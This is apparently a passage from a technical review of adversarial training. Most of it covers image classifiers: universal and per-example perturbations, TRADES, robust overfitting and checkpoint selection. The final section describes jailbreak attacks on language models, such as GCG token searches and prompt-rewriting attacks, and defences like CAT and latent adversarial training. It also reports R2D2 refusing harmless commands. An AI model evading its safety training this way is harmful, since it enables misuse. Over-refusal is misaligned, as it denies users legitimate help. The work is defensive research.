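Down to about 83% clean accuracy, training with groups of 64 gives more robustness than per-example training at similar clean accuracy, usually by 2 to 6 units. For example, per-example training reached a robustness of 38.1 at 89.70% clean accuracy, while groups of 64 reached 44.1 at 89.94%. Groups of 64 had a robustness of 38.1 at 91.62% clean accuracy, so they lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy for the same robustness, instead of 3.6.

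Of the 36 per-example networks, 23 are dominated by some network trained with groups of 64. The other 13 are more robust than any network trained with groups of 64, but their clean accuracy is 80.4% or less. No network trained with groups of 64 fell below 83% clean accuracy, so the sweep can't show which method is better for a developer who would accept a very large loss of clean accuracy.

Individual figures in the sweep are noisy. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the robustness of per-example training should change smoothly with the budget, but it was 55.8 at a budget of 18, 93.3 at 22 and 63.8 at 26. A gap of 6 units between two networks is therefore weak evidence by itself. The advantage of groups of 64 is more convincing because it appears along most of the curve.

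Training seems able to add some robustness without reducing clean accuracy. With groups of 64, the network reached a robustness of 22.7 at 93.4% clean accuracy, slightly above the undefended network's accuracy. This small gain may come from the 65 epochs of fine-tuning, which the undefended network did not have.

### The separate effects of ε and σ

These rows from Mummadi and colleagues' full results change one setting at a time. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robustness.

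| Setting | Per-example | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 91.8% / 30.6 | 93.6% / 20.7 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 85.4% / 42.3 | 92.0% / 29.9 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 14$ | 71.8% / 61.3 | 90.6% / 37.6 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 26$ | 62.2% / 63.8 | 84.1% / 51.1 |
| $\sigma = 0.3$, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 84.0% / 40.6 | 92.5% / 27.9 |
| $\sigma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 83.0% / 50.6 | 91.4% / 32.9 |

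The budget $\varepsilon$ affects clean accuracy far more than the weight $\sigma$ does. For groups of 64, raising $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 26 lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points and adds about 30 units of robustness. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and adds 5 units, so $\sigma$ is useful for fine adjustments. Per-example training is much more sensitive to the budget and loses nearly 30 points of clean accuracy over the same range of $\varepsilon$.

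In per-example training, $\sigma = 0.9$ gave higher clean accuracy than $\sigma = 0.3$ at every budget tested from 14 up, for example 68.2% against 61.7% at a budget of 26. It is unclear why, since $\sigma = 0.3$ puts more weight on clean images, which should help clean accuracy.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tested the effect of adding clean images to per-example adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8, training only on perturbed images gave 79.6% accuracy on clean images and 41.9% under attack. Making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%. At a budget of 2, both changes were below one point.

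### The ImageNet subset

Mummadi's team repeated the comparison on 200 ImageNet classes with a larger network, groups of 32, and $\sigma$ equal to 0.5 or 1. The undefended network had 77.6% clean accuracy and a robustness of 8.4. Here the advantage of sharing depends on how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to lose:

| Clean accuracy at least | Per-example | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
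| 77% | none | 15.9 |
| 74% | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| 72% | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| 70% | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| 66% | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| 60% | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| 57% | 32.1 | 30.1 |

Sharing perturbations is clearly better than per-example training at clean accuracies between about 70% and 73%. For example, reaching a robustness of 28.9 lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points with groups of 32 and by 10.9 points with per-example training. The methods are nearly equal around 75%, and per-example training is equal or slightly ahead at 57% to 60%. Mummadi and colleagues limit their claim that sharing is better to the range from 67% to 74%.

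The choice of $\sigma$ matters more here than on CIFAR-10. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a budget of 8, training with groups of 32 gave a robustness of 12.7 at 72.8% clean accuracy, while per-example training gave 17.9 at 71.5%. With $\sigma = 1$, groups of 32 reached 25.6 at nearly the same clean accuracy. A developer who tried only equal weights ($\sigma = 0.5$) could easily have concluded that sharing perturbations was worse.

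### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off is unavoidable for some data. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One robust feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the $d$ fragile features is a random number with a mean of $\eta$ times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single fragile feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every fragile feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to flip the sign of the robust feature, which is always +1 or −1.

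| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fragile features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Robust feature | 95% | 95% |

No classifier can combine the best of both rows. If the robust feature is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1 - \text{clean accuracy}\big)$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

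A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies 1% of examples. The robust feature is wrong on 5% of examples, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of those and has to follow the fragile features on the rest. Under attack, an example whose robust feature is right looks like a clean example of the other class whose robust feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets at least four fifths of these attacked examples wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most about a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

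More data doesn't help in this example, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Real images may not be like this, but Tsipras's team found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. When the team trained ordinary classifiers on the most predictive pixels and then added less predictive pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

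### TRADES: setting the exchange rate

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

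$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(w, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network gives for $x$, and $D$ measures how far two such lists differ, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the total loss is 0.33 for $\beta = 1$ and 1.46 for $\beta = 6$.

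TRADES compares the perturbed output with the clean output, whereas the half-and-half loss described earlier compares it with the true label. An image that the network misclassifies in the same way before and after the attack therefore adds nothing to the TRADES penalty. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the divergence between the two outputs and its gradient are both zero at the image itself.

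Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As $\beta$ increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a rapidly shrinking gain in robust accuracy. The gain is about 4 points between $\beta = 0.1$ and 1, but a third of a point between 4 and 5. On MNIST, where the task is easier and the budget small, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

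With a larger network, $\beta = 1$ gave 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under PGD, both higher than the 87.3% and 47.0% of the network from Mądry's team. Raising $\beta$ to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.9% and raised accuracy under PGD to 56.6%. Boundary error, the gap between the two accuracies, fell from 39.5% to 28.3%. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, still uses $\beta = 6$ for CIFAR-10.

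### Why universal robustness may cost less

In the example from Tsipras's team, as in the earlier four-point example, a universal attacker can push only one of the two classes towards the boundary. If the classes are equally common, the same argument shows that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 59.5% accuracy under universal attack, a much looser limit than the 19% for per-example attack. The network may therefore be able to keep more of its fragile features.

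Real universal perturbations also seem to use fewer of these features. As described earlier, Park and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the added perturbations, and universal perturbations taught them much less about real classes than per-example ones did. The team then varied how many images shared a perturbation:

| Images sharing a perturbation | Accuracy of the new network on ordinary images |
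|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

Most of the useful signal disappears as groups grow from 8 to 32 images. This fits the CIFAR-10 sweep, in which groups of 8 did about as well as per-example training and groups of 64 did better. If perturbations for groups of 8 still exploit many predictive features, training against them would force the network to stop using those features too. The match is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks, images and kinds of budget.

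Splitting the budget between images doesn't fully explain the loss of signal. Perturbations made for a single image with half the usual budget gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for two images sharing a full budget. Sharing seems to change which features the attack can use. Restricting the images to one class hardly restored the signal, raising accuracy from 23.2% to 23.9%.

Universal perturbations are also easier for people to recognise. When magnified, those aimed at a particular class often contained patterns such as a bird's head or the outline of a car. Park's team cut 64 random patches from each perturbation and tested them separately, and the patches that worked best looked most like the target class. Universal perturbations still had some effect after the team shifted them across the image, whereas per-example perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than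 eight pixels.

If universal perturbations imitate real features of a class, a network that learns to ignore them might lose something it needs to classify clean images. This could count against the idea that universal robustness requires little loss of clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the directions in which networks are vulnerable to universal perturbations coincide with directions important for classifying clean images. However, when Park's team amplified a universal perturbation made for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network did not respond to it, so robust networks can evidently classify images without those particular cues.

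The experiments with relabelled images support the explanation only indirectly, because they measure what a new network can learn from a perturbation, not how much clean accuracy a network loses by ignoring the same features. The trade-off curves are still the better evidence that universal robustness reduces clean accuracy less than per-example robustness does.

### Can data, larger networks and better training reduce the cost?

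How more training data affects the loss of clean accuracy depends on what causes the loss. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, because it acted as a form of data augmentation. With more images, ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy. Extra data can therefore increase the measured loss, because ordinary training also benefits from it.

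But robust features may take more data to learn, in which case extra images should help. The TRADES penalty needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which an ordinary network first labels the extra images and the robust network then trains on both sets. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says that unlabelled data has improved the trade-off, but that the trade-off is still hard to handle. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, whose training set includes synthetic images, is only about a point less accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's ordinary network. But it is also much larger, so the comparison understates the accuracy lost to robust training.

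In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared several per-example methods on a small and a large network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. MART gives misclassified images more weight, and RAAT is the team's own method.

| Training | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.9% / 46.7% | 87.5% / 51.0% |
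| TRADES | 79.7% / 47.6% | 85.4% / 51.9% |
| MART | 77.9% / 46.7% | 82.8% / 50.9% |
| RAAT | 83.7% / 47.9% | 87.5% / 51.8% |

With PGD training, the Wide-ResNet scores more than four points higher than ResNet-18 on both clean accuracy and robustness. RAAT improves on PGD training by about one point on both measures for ResNet-18, but improves only robustness for the Wide-ResNet. Using the larger network therefore helps more than switching to RAAT, the newest training method. The table doesn't show that larger networks lose less clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, because ordinary training would probably also do better on the larger network.

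Whether one training method dominates another can depend on the attack. Under ten-step PGD, MART on ResNet-18 scored 53.6% and PGD training scored 51.8%, so MART appeared to trade clean accuracy for robustness. Under AutoAttack the two are equally robust, so MART loses five points of clean accuracy without gaining robustness.

Summary scores can also hide a choice about how to weight clean accuracy against robustness. Wang and colleagues list one network with 84.1% clean accuracy and 49.8% under AutoAttack, and another with 82.1% and 50.7%. The first has the higher ordinary average, but the second has the higher harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to the lower of the two scores. Neither network is better on both measures, so their ranking depends only on how the formula weights them.

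RAAT builds on the finding that some perturbations lower clean accuracy without adding robustness. The team weakened the attack on images that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of size 0.8 could already push across a decision boundary. This hardly changed robustness, and a suitable reduction in attack strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

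Ye and colleagues did well by attacking mainly images near a boundary, but their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the RAAT experiment. Their method also attacked misclassified images and some with larger margins, whereas the RAAT experiment singled out correctly classified images extremely close to a boundary. Ye's method still lost most of the clean accuracy that full PGD training loses. Ordinary training reached 89.3% clean accuracy in that study, about ten points more than either full or selective PGD training.

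There is less recent evidence for universal attacks. The entropy-based defence of Sun and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 4 points on seven networks. VGG19 on ImageNet lost 4 points and still reached only 43.1% accuracy under attack, while a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 lost 3 points and reached 86.0%. Each network's result reflects only one weight on the perturbed images, and testing a range of weights would show whether VGG19 could have had a better trade-off.

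## How should validation data guide tuning and stopping?

Changing the training settings trades clean accuracy against robustness, so a developer has to choose which settings to use and which epoch's network to keep. Using the test images to make these choices would bias the final test score. The developer therefore needs a separate validation set, used only to compare candidate networks.

### What has to be set

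Training on clean, per-example and universal batches involves at least six choices. Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues made them very differently on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Universal training (Shafahi) | Shared training (Mummadi) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on perturbed images | 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Training budget | 8 | 2 to 26 |
| Attack steps | 1 per batch, of size 8 | 4 per batch, each half the budget |
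| Reset of the perturbation | never | every batch |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold after 40,000 and 60,000 batches | 0.0025, cut tenfold after 50 epochs |
| Length of training | 80,000 batches, about 205 epochs | 65 epochs, starting from a trained network |

Trying every combination of settings usually takes too much compute. Mummadi's sweep varied only three settings and needed 108 runs, or about 15 days on one machine at the speed the team measured. Three values for each of six settings would take 729 runs and more than 100 days. It makes sense to start with the training budget, which affected the results of that sweep far more than the mixing weight did.

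Developers must validate every candidate network against the same attack. If each network were tested only against its own training attack, the comparison would favour networks trained on weak attacks, and the FGSM-trained network described earlier would rank first despite having no robustness to PGD. Developers can tune the training budget, but the validation budget must also stay the same for every candidate and should reflect the attack that the network has to withstand.

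### Separate images for fitting and scoring a universal attack

A per-example attack can run directly on the validation images, because a real attacker would also have the image they are attacking. A universal attacker doesn't know future inputs, so the developer has to fit the perturbation on one set of images and evaluate it on another. Otherwise the perturbation is tailored to the images used to evaluate it and looks stronger than it is.

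The four-point classifier from earlier shows the problem. Suppose the attacker fits a shift of at most 0.5 on the two positive examples, with scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The best shift is −0.5, which misclassifies one of them, so the error on the fitting set is 50%. The same shift causes no errors on the two negative examples. The true universal error over all four is 25%.

In general, let $\hat\delta$ be the perturbation with the highest average loss on a random fitting set. Then, on average over fitting sets,

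$$\text{loss of } \hat\delta \text{ on its fitting images} \;\ge\; R_{\text{uni}} \;\ge\; \text{loss of } \hat\delta \text{ on new images}$$

The first inequality holds for the same reason that the group risk in shared training is at least the universal risk. The second holds because $R_{\text{uni}}$ is the maximum over all perturbations and $\hat\delta$ is only one of them. Scoring on new images therefore has the opposite bias. If the fitting set is too small, the attack looks weaker than the best universal attack, and the network looks more robust than it is.

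The attack of Shafahi and colleagues on Inception-V3 became much stronger once they fitted the perturbation on more than 1,000 images, the number of classes in ImageNet. Lack of computation does not explain the weaker attacks from smaller sets, because the team made 100 passes over 500 images, which takes as many image gradients as ten passes over 5,000.

Their results also show that scoring an attack on training images can overstate its effect. On InceptionV1, the attack lowered accuracy by 59.7 points on training images and 49.9 points on validation images. On VGG16, the drops were 58.3 and 48.4 points. Part of the difference is because the networks classified more of the training images correctly before the attack, so their accuracy had further to fall.

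Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, separated their data more cleanly. Their attack adds the same vector to the numerical representation of every word or word fragment in a sentence. They fitted the vector on 90% of the training data, used the other 10% to decide when to stop, and tested it on sentences used for neither. However, they had already used those test sentences to choose the classifier, so its measured accuracy on unperturbed sentences may be slightly too high.

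They also varied the share of training data used for fitting from 10% to 90%. On film reviews, accuracy under attack was 66.3% with 10% of the data, 59.2% with 20%, 66.3% with 30% and 66.2% with 90%. Accuracy showed no trend, so 10% was apparently enough, but the seven-point jumps suggest the attack's success depended partly on chance. A developer should therefore run a universal attack several times and keep the perturbation that does the most damage on images set aside for this purpose.

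The attack's own settings may need less careful tuning. Park and colleagues varied its step size, batch size and number of epochs, and found that these had little effect as long as the step size wasn't extreme and the attack ran for long enough.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, extra epochs rarely reduce test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. This is robust overfitting, and it also occurred on the other datasets they tried:

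| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

With a more gradual reduction in the learning rate, robust accuracy still declined, and its peak was lower. Larger networks were more robust at their best epoch but also lost robustness afterwards.

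The choice of epoch can distort comparisons between methods. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES came from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they kept the best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training, it reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack. Much of TRADES's apparent lead therefore came from when training stopped.

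Rice's team had picked those checkpoints using the test set, which leaks information about the test set into the choice of model. They then held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. For a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. With 1,000 images, the standard error at this accuracy is about 1.6 points, small enough to detect a fall of several points.

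Clean accuracy cannot replace robust accuracy as a stopping signal, because it can rise while robust accuracy falls. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network classified correctly under PGD at its best epoch but not at its last. At the last epoch, the network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly when they were unperturbed. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent. Between the best and last checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.4% while robust accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.7%.

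These experiments all used per-example attacks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is milder at a budget of 2 than at larger budgets. Universal training also uses a weaker attack, so it may suffer less from robust overfitting, though this is a guess. The best epoch can also differ between attacks. In one of Yan's runs with Muon, a newer optimiser, accuracy fell from 39.7% to 38.6% between the two checkpoints under attacks limited by largest pixel change, but rose from 63.1% to 67.2% under attacks limited by Euclidean length. A developer who cares about universal attacks should therefore track accuracy under them separately.

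### Remedies for robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with several standard remedies on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy on test images. For early stopping, the last column gives the accuracy of the checkpoint chosen using validation data.

| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
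| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images labelled by another network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only adding the extra images to early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone. With them, robust accuracy varied by about four points from epoch to epoch, even late in training. The sampling error on 10,000 test images is only half a point, so the checkpoints really differed, and validation data could help find a good one. The 59.8% robust accuracy is probably slightly optimistic because the team used the test set to pick that epoch.

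Later methods have narrowed the gap between the best and last checkpoints. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, which gives the attacker a different objective from the defender, eliminates robust overfitting. At the best checkpoint, BETA does about as well as earlier methods, so its main advantage is that the stopping time matters less. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 50.72% at the best checkpoint and 50.70% at the last for ReBAT, and 51.00% and 50.71% for its own method, RPAT++.

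Overfitting persists with standard training, under which robust accuracy fell four points in Yan's experiment. With Muon it fell only 0.2 points, from 43.9% to 43.7%. The last Muon network was less robust than the best gradient-descent network, but its clean accuracy was 85.7%, about seven points higher. Even when overfitting is mild, developers have to choose between clean accuracy and robustness.

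### Catching a sudden collapse

Robust overfitting is usually gradual, but training with one-step attacks can also fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, described earlier. *SORA* reports that this collapse often happens within a single epoch and that most one-step methods can't recover from it. During the collapse, accuracy under FGSM can rise above clean accuracy, so validating with the training attack would misleadingly show an improvement.

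The standard check is a short PGD attack on held-out images. Ten steps on 1,000 images take about 10,000 passes, while an epoch of one-step training on 50,000 images takes 100,000, so checking after every epoch adds about 10% to the computation. If PGD accuracy suddenly drops, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the drop and change the settings. The check should continue to the end of training because the drop can recur. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) found that limiting the size of the weights partly prevented this drop, but that it could still return at any point.

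*SORA* also proposes a cheaper warning sign, PertAlign. It is the cosine similarity between two input gradients, one at the point where the attack computes its step and one at the perturbed image:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign} = \frac{g \cdot g'}{\|g\|_2\,\|g'\|_2}$$

If $g = (3, 4)$ and $g' = (4, 3)$, their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, and the loss rises in nearly the same direction at both points. If $g' = (4, -3)$, the similarity is zero, which suggests that the loss surface has bent sharply and that one step is no longer a good attack. One-step training already computes nearly everything needed for both gradients. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

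Settings that prevent collapse on one dataset may fail on another. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, *SORA* measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 1.9% for N-FGSM and 35.5% for its own method, which adapts the step size during training. Tuning a fast method can therefore use up the computation it saves. One-step training takes a quarter as many passes as seven-step PGD, so it loses its advantage if finding good settings takes more than four runs.

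### Which checkpoint is best?

Validation gives several scores for each checkpoint, and the developer needs a rule for combining them. Here are three invented checkpoints, with accuracy in percent:

| Checkpoint | Clean | PGD | Universal | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 20 | 88 | 67.0 | 20 |
| Second | 87 | 46 | 86 | 73.0 | 46 |
| Third | 90 | 38 | 87 | 71.7 | 38 |

The second checkpoint has the best average and the best worst case, while the first has the highest universal accuracy. A developer who requires at least 89% clean accuracy and then maximises PGD accuracy would choose the third. No checkpoint beats another on every measure, so the choice depends on which attacks and errors matter to the developer.

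The average also depends on an implicit choice of weights. Suppose clean and universal accuracy get equal weight and PGD accuracy gets weight $p$. The second checkpoint scores highest if $p$ is above 0.2, the third if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the first if it is below 0.1. A low $p$ might suit a camera whose attacker can only put a sticker on the lens, while a website that accepts uploaded images would need a higher one.

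At equal budgets, the worst-case rule is nearly the same as choosing by PGD accuracy, just as worst-of training is nearly the same as per-example training. Choosing by universal accuracy alone is unreliable in this example because the scores differ by only one point, and with 2,000 validation images each has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

The same disagreement occurs in real networks. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, a stronger training attack raised ReBAT's AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. A developer who looked only at robust accuracy would prefer the stronger attack, but one who averaged robust and clean accuracy would not.

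### Selection bias

The best score among many candidates is usually too high, because it tends to reflect luck as well as quality. This selection bias affects the final result if the developer reports the score from the same data used to choose the candidate.

Mummadi's CIFAR-10 sweep, which counted errors on only 512 test images, shows how large the bias could be. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to 25%, and at that accuracy the standard error is

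$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{512}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 points. Suppose several networks all have a true accuracy of 25% and independent sampling errors. The best of ten would then score about 28% on average, and the best of 108 nearly 30%, although none is better than the others. The bias in the real sweep should be smaller because every network faced the same 512 images, so part of the error is shared.

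The sweep's trade-off curves keep the settings that performed best on the scoring images, and those may include networks on which the attack happened to fail. Fitting the perturbations on separate images, as the team did, doesn't remove this bias. The bias should be similar for all three group sizes because each had 36 settings, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual figures. A developer who adopts one of the settings should measure its robustness again on new images.

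Choosing an epoch within one run seems to cause less trouble. In Rice's experiments, the checkpoint chosen on validation data scored almost as well on the test set as the best checkpoint, probably because robust accuracy changes fairly smoothly from epoch to epoch. But Yan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing checkpoints on a small validation subset may have biased their results.

A weak validation attack adds a different bias, which more images can't fix. When many candidates are compared, the one selected may score well only because the attack works poorly on it. One method described earlier, for example, beat PGD training under ten-step PGD but only tied with it under AutoAttack. The final test therefore needs a stronger attack as well as new images. Ye et al. and Mummadi et al. both tested with many more PGD steps than they used in training.

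### A tuning procedure

These steps assume CIFAR-10 and a developer who cares about both universal and per-example attacks. The numbers are reasonable starting points, but no experiment has shown them to be optimal.

1. Before training, write down the budget for each attack, the lowest acceptable clean accuracy and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
2. Split the 50,000 training images into 43,000 for the weights, 5,000 for fitting universal attacks and 2,000 for validation. Leave the 10,000 test images alone.
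3. Try a few widely spaced training budgets first. Then adjust the mixing weights, the attack steps and the update rule for $\delta$, keeping the validation attacks fixed.
4. After every epoch, save a checkpoint and measure clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images. If PGD accuracy collapses, stop the run and go back to the last good checkpoint.
5. Every ten epochs, and at the epochs with the highest PGD accuracy, fit a new universal perturbation on the 5,000 fitting images and score it on the validation images. Do not reuse the $\delta$ from training, which may lag behind the weights. Ten passes over the fitting images take about as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training.
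6. Use the rule from step 1 to choose three to five candidates. Train each of their settings again with new random seeds, and attack the resulting networks on the validation images with more PGD steps and several restarts. Drop any setting whose accuracy falls sharply or varies widely between seeds.
7. Choose one network and freeze it. Run AutoAttack on the test images. Then fit several universal perturbations on all 7,000 held-out images, using more steps than before and different loss caps, and score each on the test images.
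8. Report clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest universal accuracy, along with the budgets and the number of settings tried. If the result is disappointing and tuning resumes, use new test images for the next final score.

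## Do the same choices arise in training language models?

Developers who train a language model to withstand attacks also have to decide which inputs share a perturbation, how often to recompute it and what clean data to mix in. But words can't change by small amounts, so developers usually perturb numbers inside the model instead of the text.

### From words to vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 2 units but can only change a token by swapping it for another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible phrases of 20 tokens, and the gradient only roughly indicates which swap to try. R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on phrases found by a gradient-guided token search called GCG. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous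 Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for one such attack.

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its layers then turn the embeddings into activations, also called latent states. Both are continuous, so PGD works on them. An embedding perturbation adds a small vector to each token's embedding, and a latent perturbation does the same to the activations at a deeper layer.

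Most perturbed embeddings match no token, so the model trains against attacks that nobody could type. If the budget covered every internal change that a real prompt could cause, the worst perturbation would be at least as harmful as the worst prompt. Nobody knows how large that budget would have to be, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. Xhonneux's team found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points. For simplified transformers, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on the error under token attacks, and this bound shrinks as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

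### Continuous attacks on each prompt

The usual goal is a model that refuses harmful requests even when an attacker tries to get around its safety training. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. Let $L(w, x, y)$ be minus the log probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$. For each prompt, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT, takes ten gradient steps to find the embedding perturbation $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most likely. It then trains the weights on

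$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[L(w, x+\delta, y) - L(w, x+\delta, \hat y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[L(w, x, y)\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of refusing, the second lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour by training on harmless conversations. Mazeika's team had found that without the third term a model could end up refusing every prompt. A variant, CAPO, drops the harmless data and compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model.

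A full CAPO run took about 553,000 passes, and R2D2 took 299 times as many. CAT was also more robust than R2D2 on the same base model. In a test of only 40 requests, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 4 requests (10%) against CAT and 16 (40%) against R2D2.

The R2D2 model refused a blunt command to tell a story but complied when the same request came as a polite question, apparently because the harmful requests in its training were mostly commands. Common benchmarks missed this problem because many of them omit the chat formatting that real users' messages go through, and without that formatting the model seemed as useful as before. Xhonneux's team wrote 40 harmless commands to test for the problem, and their own models refused far fewer of them than R2D2 did.

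For CAPO, one-step attacks worked about as well as ten-step attacks, but with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, which combines embedding attacks with some token attacks and takes about as long to run as CAT.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into early layers $f$ and later layers $g$ and trained on

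$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

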